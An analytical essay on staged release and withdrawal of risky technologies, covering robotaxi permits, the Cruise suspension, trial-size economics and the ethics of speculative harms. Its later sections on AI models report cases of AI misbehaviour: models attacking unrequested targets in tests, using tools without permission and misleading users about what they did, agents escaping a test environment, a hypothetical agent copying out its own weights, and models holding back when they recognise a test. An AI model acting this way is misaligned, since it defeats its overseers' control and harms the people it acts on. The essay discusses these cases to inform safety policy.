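Frontier AI models meet the first and third of Gardiner's conditions more clearly than the second. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are unreliable, and human extinction would be unacceptable. The second condition requires that people care little about the potential gains, but new medicines and higher incomes matter a great deal to people who are ill or poor. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban.

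The objection that waiting also causes irreversible losses is weaker against a short delay than against a ban, because a short delay postpones most of the benefits and loses only some of them. Even those losses are permanent, since someone who dies next year can't use a medicine that arrives in five years. But six months of testing whether a model can escape its developer's control would give up far less than a ban, and could reveal a reason not to deploy the model while that choice is still available.

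## Releasing in stages, and withdrawing what proves harmful

A company that can't choose between waiting and deploying to everyone can deploy to a few people first. A staged release goes like this:

1. The company or a regulator chooses who will be exposed, where, and for how long.
2. It writes down what it will measure and which result will stop the release.
3. It monitors users and bystanders throughout.
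4. At the end of the stage it expands the release, holds it at its present size, or withdraws the product.

Drug makers already release new drugs gradually. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar rollout for studying how chatbots affect mental health. Their paper sets out research priorities agreed at a meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore.

The second step needs care because a company that has already planned its launch can usually explain away a bad result. Suppose again that the regulator tolerates one serious injury per million hours from the home robot that lifts frail people out of bed. A thousand robots working around the clock complete a million hours in about six weeks. In that time, the fleet will seriously injure one person on average if the robots injure people at the tolerated rate, and five if they are five times as dangerous. The table shows how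 often each stopping rule would lead to the wrong decision.

| Stop the release after | Chance of stopping an acceptable robot | Chance of missing one five times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2 injuries | 26% | 4% |
| 3 injuries | 8% | 12% |
| 4 injuries | 2% | 27% |

No rule avoids both stopping acceptable robots and letting harmful ones continue, but the regulator should lean toward lower thresholds for stopping a trial, because it can resume a trial it stopped by mistake but can't undo a serious injury.

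Test results also go out of date when the product changes. Srivastava (*R-BED*, 2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the parts of the system it depends on. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds, and a separate program blocks any refund over $100. If the company replaces the AI model, its tests of the blocking program still count, but it must repeat its tests of how the agent treats customers. The idea is sensible, though Srivastava says nobody has shown that the method improves decisions.

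### Why companies skip the trial

Guerreiro and colleagues argue that a company left to itself will skip trials that society would want, both because it bears little of the harm to people outside the company and because it tends to expect that harm to be smaller than everyone else does.

Suppose a city has a million people, and a company has written a program that applies for jobs on its users' behalf. Each user gains 1 per period, which the company collects as the price. If the program is harmful, it floods employers with applications and does damage of 2.5 per user to everyone else. Society puts the chance of this at 80%, so each user makes society worse off by 1 on average (1 − 0.8 × 2.5 = −1). There are two equally important periods, and the company can withdraw the program after the first. If the company pays for none of the damage, it will sell to everyone immediately.

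How large a trial would society want? Take Guerreiro and colleagues' information formula, *(m/κ)^α*, with *α* at 0.5 and certainty at *κ* = one million users. A trial on *m* = 10,000 people then has a 10% chance of being informative, and a 50% chance would take 250,000 people. The best size, up to a maximum of *κ*, is

*m = κ × [αGN/(cκ)]^(1/(1 − α))*,

where *N* is the population, *c* is the average loss per trial user, and *G* is the average gain per person from knowing the truth before the second period. Here *c* is 1 and *G* is 0.2, because there is a 20% chance that the program is harmless and will bring each person a gain of 1. The answer is 10,000 people. The trial costs society 10,000 on average and has a one-in-ten chance of producing knowledge worth 200,000, so it is worth 10,000 overall.

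### Why a tax on harm doesn't fix this

Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the damage for this kind of problem. If the company shared society's beliefs, such a tax would make it run the trial society wants. But an optimistic company expects to pay less tax than society expects it to owe. The table applies the tax to three companies with different beliefs.

| Chance of harm, according to the company | What it does under the tax | Average result for society |
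|---|---|---|
| 80% | Tries the program on 10,000 people | Gain of 10,000 |
| 60% | Tries it on 160,000 people | Loss of 80,000 |
| 30% | Sells to everyone immediately | Loss of 800,000 |

Optimistic companies skip trials too often, and they expose too many people in the trials they do run. A company that is fairly sure a trial will go well sees little risk in making it large.

A regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage that society expects. To get a trial of 10,000 people, it would have to charge 3 per trial user to the company that thinks harm is 60% likely, and 4.5 to the company that thinks harm is 30% likely. Because the more optimistic company would pay more, each has a reason to overstate how likely it thinks harm is, and the regulator can't check what a company really believes. A single rate for both would make one trial too small or the other too large.

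The tax is weaker still because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and because users who overlook a harm to themselves will pay full price for the product, which removes another reason for the company to be careful.

### The two-stage permit

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a permit instead. In the first stage, the regulator either allows full release or limits it to a set number of users, here 10,000. In the second, it reviews the results and either approves the program or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company believes, because all three companies in the table want to expose at least 10,000 people, so the limit works on each of them. The limit also works on a company that couldn't pay for the damage.

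The regulator needs to be right about the risk, because the model measures success by society's beliefs. If the company's 30% estimate of the chance of harm was correct, selling to everyone would have been worth 950,000 on average, while the permit would deliver only 72,500. That loss is about as large as the loss from letting the same company sell to everyone when society's 80% estimate is correct. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that damages or taxes work better where companies know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the danger. Companies and regulators don't agree about the danger of frontier AI, which favors the permit, but it also means that a regulator should pay for good evidence before it sets the limit.

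### When only full release is sure to inform

In the example, *κ* equals the whole population, so nobody can be certain of learning the truth unless everyone uses the program. Society would lose 800,000 to get that certainty. It is better to run the small trial and accept that nine times out of ten it will be inconclusive.

In this model, the regulator should withdraw the program after an uninformative trial, because the chance of harm is still 80%. A company would surely protest that the trial had found no harm. The regulator has to be able to reply that the trial was too small to find any, and this will be convincing only if the regulator said beforehand what an informative result would look like.

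If the harm were more common, so that 10,000 users were certain to reveal it, the same trial would be worth 190,000 instead of 10,000. The best trial size also depends on *α*. If *α* is 0.1, the best trial has about 13,000 people and a 65% chance of being informative. If *α* is 0.9, the chance of learning is almost proportional to the number of users, as in Gans's model, and the formula gives a trial of less than one person, so no trial is worth running.

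If a release can't be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues have the regulator skip the trial, approving the product if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and banning it otherwise. They get this result by giving the second period no weight. That goes too far for a product like the AI tutor, because a bad result from one group of schools could still be used to protect the rest. It does suit a product that can't be kept to one group once it is released.

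### California's ladder of permits

California has used a version of the two-stage permit for years. A robotaxi company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current rules, adopted on April 28. Testing must cover 50,000 miles in each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, area, speed and weather conditions instead of banning it.

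The mileage requirement is low. A car that crashed ten times as often as the average Michigan driver would still have about a 5% chance of completing the 100,000 miles without a crash. The requirement therefore screens out very bad cars, and the decision depends mostly on the safety case and on the DMV's judgment of what counts as an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). The law firm also lists seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, that require a modified permit, with more miles and a new review of the safety case. This rule is close to Srivastava's idea.

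### How California withdrew Cruise's cars

One example of withdrawal is the DMV's decision to suspend the San Francisco deployment of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Robotaxis had gained full access to the city in August 2023 (Automotive Fleet, *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco*, 2023), although the city had asked the Public Utilities Commission to let them expand incrementally (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC*, 2023).

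On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise explained that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is reasonable after many minor collisions, but here it may have made her injuries worse.

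Cruise met officials the next day. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe performance and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. The suspension returned Cruise to an earlier stage, in which it could still test with a safety driver.

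SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that a law firm hired by Cruise found no intentional deception. Even if that is right, the regulator went 11 days without the most important evidence, and driverless cars with the same fault could stay on the road for 22 days. Regulators can't apply a stopping rule until they have the information that would trigger it. California now requires companies to report more, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, but much of this information still comes from the companies themselves.

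The suspension had no fixed length, and Cruise could have worked its way back through the stages. But in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Companies know that a withdrawal can become permanent, which gives them a strong reason to play down an early accident.

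### Test zones in Japan and sandboxes in Europe

Japan has limited early trials to certain places. In 2003 the government approved a special zone in Fukuoka where developers could test robots on public streets, and in 2011 Tsukuba began trials of small personal vehicles, such as Segways, on its sidewalks. Since April 2023 national law has allowed small remote-controlled delivery robots on sidewalks across the country. A zone works well for containing a physical robot, which can't travel far, but it wouldn't contain software that anyone can reach online.

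Under Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, national authorities supervise trials in regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops and tests its system under an agreed plan and the authority can suspend the trial. Article 60 covers trials outside a sandbox for certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These trials may last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. The people involved must normally consent, and the tester must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

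That last requirement is a good one. An employer can reconsider an applicant the software rejected, so a faulty trial needn't deprive anyone of a job. The time limit is more of a problem, since some harms take longer than a year to appear. An amending law has also postponed much of the Act. The main duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

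Guerreiro and colleagues see Europe's approach as close to the permit they describe, whereas the United States relies mostly on lawsuits and enforcement after harm has occurred. California's robotaxi rules are an exception to the US approach.

### Releasing AI models in stages

No comparable permit covers frontier AI models in the United States, so their developers design the stages themselves.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had little control over access to the technology. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. Releasing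 in stages let OpenAI delay the larger versions, but it couldn't withdraw any version once it had published the weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues note that when they first presented their theory, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks, and they cite Glasswing as a case of a company doing so. The restriction was also meant to let defenders find and fix security holes before attackers had a similar model. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, though they don't credit a particular model. A trial among security teams can teach evaluators much more about hacking than about what a lonely teenager or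 a fraudster would do with the model.

OpenAI's stages for GPT-6 Astra were much shorter. It announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that a limited set of organizations would get the model from September 3, and paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". A few days is too little time to learn much from the first group. Making the public version refuse advanced requests about hacking was a more useful limit.

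Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute published results from pre-release tests of a version with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. The model attacked a software supplier it had not been asked to attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's documentation says Astra respected more restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, as Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports. A model can break fewer rules in total and still break the most serious ones more often, and a stopping rule based on the total would miss that increase.

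OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. In OpenAI's tests, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to Saachi Jain, quoted in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. Misleading users is especially bad for a staged release, which depends on accurate reports of what happened. Some safety measures had worsened since GPT-6 Astra, so a good result for one version would have been a poor reason to trust the next.

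*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) calls the decision a cancellation, but Origo reports that OpenAI may train later models from the same base. If it does, the faults could return under a different name, and OpenAI should repeat the tests that caught them.

### Harms that appear late or only at scale

Each stage has to last long enough for harm to show. Say a companion chatbot makes some users withdraw from their friends, but this takes a year to become noticeable. The company starts with 1,000 users, finds nothing wrong, and doubles the number every month. When the harm appears in the first group, about 4 million people will be using the chatbot. If the company had doubled the number every six months, there would be 4,000. In general, a release that starts with *m* people and doubles every *T* months will have reached

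*m × 2^(L/T)*

people when a harm that takes *L* months to develop first shows. A company can't know *L* for a harm that nobody has thought of, but it can ask how slowly the harms it has thought of would develop, and expand no faster than that.

Other harms, such as a whole fleet of robotaxis stopping in a blackout, don't exist until the product is widespread. Even a careful study of ten cars can't measure how a thousand would affect a city's ambulances. The information formula overestimates the value of small trials here, because it gives even the smallest one some chance of success. Regulators can still prepare for such a harm if somebody foresees it. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The state didn't need to see a large fleet block an ambulance before writing that rule,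 but it would be wise to practice using it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In 2023, Meta tried to stage the release of its LLaMA model by giving the weights only to approved researchers. Copies were circulating publicly within about a week. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites this leak as a reason to regulate before a dangerous model exists, since a model can leak even if its developer never deploys it.

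People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. The Centre describes studies in which researchers removed a model's safety training with a few examples, for as little as $200. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of the safety work before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues want developers to retrain a copy for harmful purposes, as a criminal might, and see how dangerous it becomes. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove later. If a model was never trained on material about making a pathogen, users can't simply prompt it to recall that material, although someone with the right documents could still try to teach it.

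A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can also start by releasing the model only through its own servers, where the developer can still switch it off, and publish the weights after a year without serious trouble. That year would not show what people do once they have removed the safeguards, but it would reveal some faults while the developer could still withdraw the model. I see little reason to skip this step for a model near the frontier.

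### Rivals who skip the stages

Releasing a model in stages also gives competitors time to catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If a company restricts a model that is very good at hacking, defenders have roughly that long before anyone can download something similar, so the restriction is valuable only if they use the time to repair their software.

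Competition can also weaken a company's own trials. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The Centre for Future Generations says engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious next to its competitors.

A permit that binds every company removes much of this pressure within one country, because no company can gain customers by skipping a stage. It doesn't bind companies that release AI models from abroad. This hardly matters for robotaxis, since a car has to be in San Francisco to compete there, but an AI model whose weights are posted on a foreign website is available in San Francisco the same day. Guerreiro and colleagues' model has only one developer, so it can't be used to work out how strict a country should be when others are not.

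## When imagined harms should count as reasons

Suppose a city requires every home robot to have a stop button that works without the internet, in case a hacker takes over thousands of robots at once. Most people would call the rule sensible, even though nobody in the city has seen such an attack. They would object to a rule against robots that fall in love with their owners. Both harms are speculative, so something else must make only the first a reason to act.

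### How the "if" disappears

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) describes a pattern in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present". A writer begins with a reasonable conditional, for example that if scientists could ever stop aging, then withholding the treatment might amount to murder. The writer soon assumes the condition has been met and treats anyone who doubts the research as an accomplice to murder.

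Suppose there is a 20% chance that home robots will learn to read their owners' moods and, if they do, a 90% chance that companies will sell the data. The chance of both is 18%, but someone who forgets that the second estimate depends on the first will argue as though it were 90%.

Extrapolation can make a possible future look like an expected one. Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers. Paralyzed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later, and the draft suggested that at a similar rate they might match natural speech by 2020. But two figures are consistent with very different trends. A straight-line increase would have brought patients to about 22 letters a minute by 2020, while a twentyfold increase every four years would have taken them past natural speech by about 2013. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*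 (Willett and colleagues, 2023) reported that a woman with a brain implant could produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak. That result came later than the draft suggested and was less than half the speed of conversation, but it shows that the forecast wasn't fantasy.

Another way is to reverse the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that this treats uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. He is right that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to make it a top priority. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and human-level AI by 2050 looks much less remote now than it did in 2007.

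Nordmann's practical complaint is that moral attention is limited. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' moods when switched on. Similarly, a committee that spends a year on whether a robot can be guilty of a crime has less time to decide who pays when a delivery robot breaks somebody's ankle.

He accepts some forecasts. He approves of how people handled global warming, because they first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He also says one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that someone is already funding research based on it. Much speculation about AI now passes that test, since several companies openly say they are trying to build systems more capable than people.

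### Roache's reply

Another philosopher, Rebecca Roache, answered Nordmann in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, set out her main argument roughly like this:

1. Some speculative possibilities could be very harmful or very beneficial.
2. People should find out which are which, so that they can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the others, and this takes ethical analysis.
3. So people should give ethical attention to speculative possibilities.

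If ethicists wait until a harm is likely, they may be too late to do anything except deal with the damage. Roache also thinks the attention a harm gets should depend on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. A very unlikely harm can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

King and colleagues mostly side with Nordmann. They reply that Roache's own examples, such as capturing carbon to limit global warming, address existing problems. They also point to "grey goo", a scenario Eric Drexler described in 1986 in which tiny self-copying machines could consume the world. Drexler later said that manufacturing at that scale doesn't need self-copying machines. King and colleagues think the scenario probably drew attention away from less dramatic questions, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic.

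That is plausible, but they don't measure it. Another of their examples suggests that speculation isn't really the cause. They say ethicists debating stem cells have concentrated on the moral status of embryos and neglected informed consent and the exploitation of women. But scientists do destroy embryos to obtain the cells, so in this case a present problem drew attention away from others.

King and colleagues' account of the Human Genome Project also supports Roache's argument. In 1999 the project's leader, Francis Collins, imagined doctors in 2010 prescribing drugs according to a patient's genes, which was much too optimistic. But the project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and insurers might use genetic information. King and colleagues accept that this work led to useful guidelines and laws even though the predicted dates were wrong.

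### What acting early has to add

Nordmann's and Roache's points fit into one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the harm is coming, *H* its size, and *c* the cost of acting now, including the attention it takes from other problems. Let *e* be the share of the harm that people would prevent by acting now, and *w* the share they would prevent by waiting for the first signs and acting then. Acting now is worthwhile when

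*p × H × (e − w) > c*.

Nordmann worries mainly that people overestimate *p* and forget *c*. Roache's reminder about the stakes concerns *H*, and when she warns about acting too late, she is claiming that *w* is low.

The share of the harm that could still be prevented by acting later, *w*, often matters most. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault that would kill 1,000 people, and acting now would prevent 80% of the deaths. If acting later would still prevent 75%, acting now saves an average of 0.5 more lives. If acting later would prevent only 10%, acting now saves an average of 7 more. A regulator can therefore ignore one speculative harm and prepare for another that is equally bad and equally unlikely. For irreversible harms, *w* tends to be low, though a harm that builds up slowly enough may still leave time to react.

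*Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2025) lists four conditions that make it especially useful to think ahead: progress is fast, the gap between discovery and mass use may be short, the outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. Lazar thinks AI meets all four, although he calls the second contentious. Companies can send a new model to billions of people as a software update, which leaves little time to react. They have to manufacture a new kind of robot first, so they and regulators may have longer.

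### Brey's method for thinking ahead

None of this explains how to produce a good speculation. The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, offers a procedure. It takes in descriptions of a technology and forecasts of what people will make from it. It then works at three levels, which a robot that helps old people at home can illustrate:

- **The technology.** Robots sense their surroundings and act on their own, which raises questions of privacy and responsibility whatever anyone builds. Brey would ask engineers about this level, because they know the techniques best.
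- **The artifact.** This particular kind of robot has cameras and strong arms. For this level he would use existing forecasts, surveys and discussions among engineers, historians, marketing experts and others. Even science fiction can supply ideas, provided experts then check whether they are feasible.
- **The application.** A daughter uses the robot to watch her father, who has dementia and never agreed to it. Problems like this depend on who uses the machine, where, and for what.

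In the next stage, which Brey calls identification, the analyst compares each description with a checklist of harms, rights, justice and well-being. To do this, the analyst first turns every value into a condition that somebody can check. Privacy, for example, becomes the ability to control who sees information about oneself. The father can't switch off the cameras, so the robot fails that condition. Because any checklist leaves things out, Brey also wants analysts to read the ethical literature and listen to the people affected.

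At the evaluation stage, the analyst judges how serious each problem is, how likely it is to matter, and where values conflict, as the father's privacy may conflict with his safety. The analyst can stop at this assessment or go on to assign responsibilities, advise governments or recommend design changes, such as a light on the robot that shows when someone is watching.

Brey admits that parts of the method are sketchy. HLRS's *What is anticipatory ethics about?* raises a harder objection. Anticipating an unintended consequence that nobody yet knows about takes two forecasts, one to think of it and another to work out its effects. If experts get each forecast right half the time, they get both right only a quarter of the time.

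Because forecasting is unreliable, Lazar would do less of it. He would consider only what he calls the technological horizon, meaning plausible extensions of today's systems in something like today's society, and look for features that make a harm more likely without trying to predict how everything turns out. For instance, AI agents that work through a few large platforms would tend to concentrate power in the companies that run those platforms. Knowing about this tendency is useful even if something else prevents the concentration.

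Speculation beyond what we can foresee may still be worthwhile as philosophy. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, argues that the more people have to guess about a technology's features, the less their conclusions can guide practice. This seems right for detailed rules but is less convincing for simple precautions, such as keeping a way to switch the machine off, which don't depend on many details.

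### The sceptics of alarm

Other critics think alarm itself is the problem. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, describes a technopanic as an intense reaction to a new technology, often over its effects on children. One of his examples is the fear that predators would find large numbers of children through the social network MySpace. Thierer argues that journalists, politicians and interest groups gain from exaggerating such threats, and that societies usually do better to adapt to a technology than to restrict it in advance.

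In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, accuses critics of "criti-hype", which means taking a company's boasts at face value and turning them into nightmares. For example, an advertising firm says it can control what people buy, and a critic warns that it can control what people think. Lazar gives a similar example, saying that the writer Shoshana Zuboff feared targeted advertising would turn people into puppets, whereas research has found that its effects are modest at best.

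Vinsel usefully warns readers to check what companies claim their products can do before believing predictions of harm based on those claims. But a claim can be true even if a company would profit from it, and in several cases outside testers have confirmed that AI models can hack. Lazar adds that it isn't hype to say what would follow if a system had a certain ability, and that dismissing demonstrated progress as hype doesn't refute it.

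Thierer's advice works best for harms that people can survive and repair. A family can learn to use a social network more carefully, but a company can't undo the theft of a model's weights by adapting to it. His examples also come from panics that later looked foolish, so they can't show how often warnings are right.

*Don't worry about superintelligence* objects to alarm about AI in particular. It accepts that nobody yet knows how to prevent a superintelligence from being unfriendly, but argues that people can reasonably expect to solve the problem, so fear of a very improbable outcome shouldn't delay the benefits. But problems seldom solve themselves, so this expectation is reasonable only if somebody takes the danger seriously enough to work on it.

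### The record of the forecasters

If people who worry about AI were much better or much worse at forecasting than people who don't, that would be a reason to trust one side. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. When the institute later scored the questions that had come due by 2025, it found no clear relation between people's accuracy and how much catastrophic risk they expected.

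The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

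These errors are about the "if" in Nordmann's pattern. They are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a danger only because they think the necessary ability is decades away. They are much weaker evidence about the "then", because winning a mathematics medal doesn't show that a machine would hurt anyone. The experts gave the olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but it would be a mistake to raise the experts' 3% estimate of extinction by the same factor.

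### One fear that faded and one that came true

When capable language models arrived, some people predicted that synthetic text and images would destroy democratic institutions on their own. Dozens of countries then voted in 2024. Lazar cites an analysis of that year by Simon, McBride and Altay, whose title says that AI's impact on elections "is being overblown". OpenAI's fear that GPT-2 would flood the world with fake news had similarly faded. The 2024 analysis is evidence about the models of that year, and better ones may persuade more people. But the people who made the prediction explained why fake material would become easy to produce without showing that a shortage of it had been protecting elections.

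People had also imagined for decades that an AI might escape from the computer that confined it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing a game in which one person pretended to be a confined AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The general fear was correct, but the agents got out through a computer network without having to persuade anyone. Stronger isolation might therefore have helped, but training staff to resist persuasion would not have.

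Two cases are too few to show how often imagined harms come true. Counting failed predictions would also mislead, because a warning that helps reduce harm can look like a false alarm afterwards. For example, researchers warned early that machine learning could discriminate against minorities, and Lazar thinks the damage has been smaller than they feared partly because they warned people and found remedies.

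### Four questions for a speculative claim

The arguments so far suggest four questions to put to anyone who describes a future harm:

1. **Is a mechanism stated?** Each step from the machine to the harm should be something that people can examine separately.
2. **Would early signs be visible?** If they would appear in time to act, it may be safe to wait for them.
3. **What would count against the claim?** Somebody who can't name any such evidence will still be just as worried after ten quiet years, whether or not there is any danger.
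4. **What does acting on it cost?** The answer depends on the precaution, so the same claim may justify a cheap one and not an expensive one.

The table applies them to two scenarios. In the first, a hacker takes over thousands of home robots at once and uses them to injure their owners. In the second, an AI agent copies its own weights to an outside computer, so that its developer can't withdraw it.

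| Question | Hijacked home robots | An AI that copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The robots share software and an internet connection, so one security hole could expose them all. | The agent gets access to its weights, sends them out, and finds a computer to run them on. |
| Early signs | Probably visible, because hackers are likely to take over single robots first. | Partly visible, because testers can try each step, but a model that recognizes the test may hold back. |
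| Evidence against | Skilled security teams repeatedly fail to take control, or the motors are too weak to hurt anyone. | Models that experts have trained and helped still fail at the steps, or the developer's controls stop them. |
| Cost of acting | Low for a stop button that works without the internet, high for a ban. | Low for a limit on outgoing data, very high for ending development. |

The robot scenario is a good reason for precautions, and some of its early signs have already appeared. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers. In 2025, security researchers showed that an attacker could take control of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, and that the attack could spread to other robots nearby. A vacuum cleaner can't do much damage, but a robot that lifts people out of bed needs strong arms, so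 its maker can't rely on weak motors to keep people safe. The maker should install the stop button and send software updates to a few robots before the rest. None of this is a reason to take the robot away from a man who has no other carer.

The AI scenario is harder to judge because the absence of early signs would be less reassuring, so developers have a reason to choose precautions that work however the model behaves. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold them. Copying the weights out would take at least 100 days, while 10 gigabytes is still enough for more than a billion words of ordinary answers. The limit has little downside and is worth having even if the chance of an escape is small. Halting all development needs a much stronger argument, including reasons to think that less drastic controls would fail.

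Some claims fail at the first question, such as the claim that a superintelligence would defeat every precaution by means no human could imagine. This might be true, but it gives no mechanism, so a developer can't use it to choose between two safeguards. At most, it supports general measures such as slowing down or keeping the ability to stop. Anyone who wants a burdensome measure on these grounds should at least explain why systems like the present ones would lead to such a superintelligence, and what evidence would change their mind.

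## How public fear and debate change what is built and released

Public fear can change what companies build and release, whether or not it is a good reason to act. People who are afraid of driverless cars don't ride in them, legislators respond to worried voters, and a company that expects a scandal may test more carefully or say less. Researchers have measured some of these effects with surveys, but for others the best evidence is the order of events.

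### How safe people want a driverless car to be

A self-driving car that is safer than human drivers saves nobody if people refuse to ride in it. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people to find out how much safety they would demand.

The first study used a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half answered questions about a ride-hailing service with self-driving cars, and half about one with human drivers. Each person said how much safer than the average driver the service would have to be for them to accept it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

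That is more plausible than it sounds, because most drivers can be safer than the average. Suppose one driver in ten causes half of all crashes. The other nine then crash 44% less often than the average, so each of them would be at greater risk in a car that is only 10% safer than the average driver. The second study, with 896 people, avoided this problem by asking them how they ranked against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, but the median driver is safer than only half.

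People also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In the third study, with 1,925 participants, the average respondent wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, but a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Half of the participants had first read that people tend to overrate themselves. This group rated their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and accepted less safe human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

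This result counts against overconfidence as the main reason for those demands. In the first two studies, people who rated themselves highly demanded more of the cars, but that might only mean that some people give high ratings on every scale. Shariff and colleagues accept that the causal link may be weak. Their other explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. Some of this reluctance may be reasonable, since a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down, and a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once.

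The studies asked about imaginary rides, and Shariff and colleagues point out that nervous passengers often relax soon after getting in. They also think the industry has hurt itself by promising too much. Advocates often said self-driving cars would prevent about 94% of road deaths. That figure assumes the cars would prevent every crash immediately caused by human error and cause no new kinds of crash. After such a promise, people see every death as a betrayal, and psychologists have found that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them hurts them.

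### The cost of waiting for a near-perfect car

Public demands can lead to more deaths if they keep a safer machine off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many more in a RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
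| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | From the start |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

They examined 500 scenarios, and in none of them did waiting save more lives in the long run.

These numbers aren't forecasts. According to Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user chooses how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much people travel, and the model works out the deaths. So it matters which of these assumptions produces the result. In any year, the number of lives saved is roughly

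*D × s × a*,

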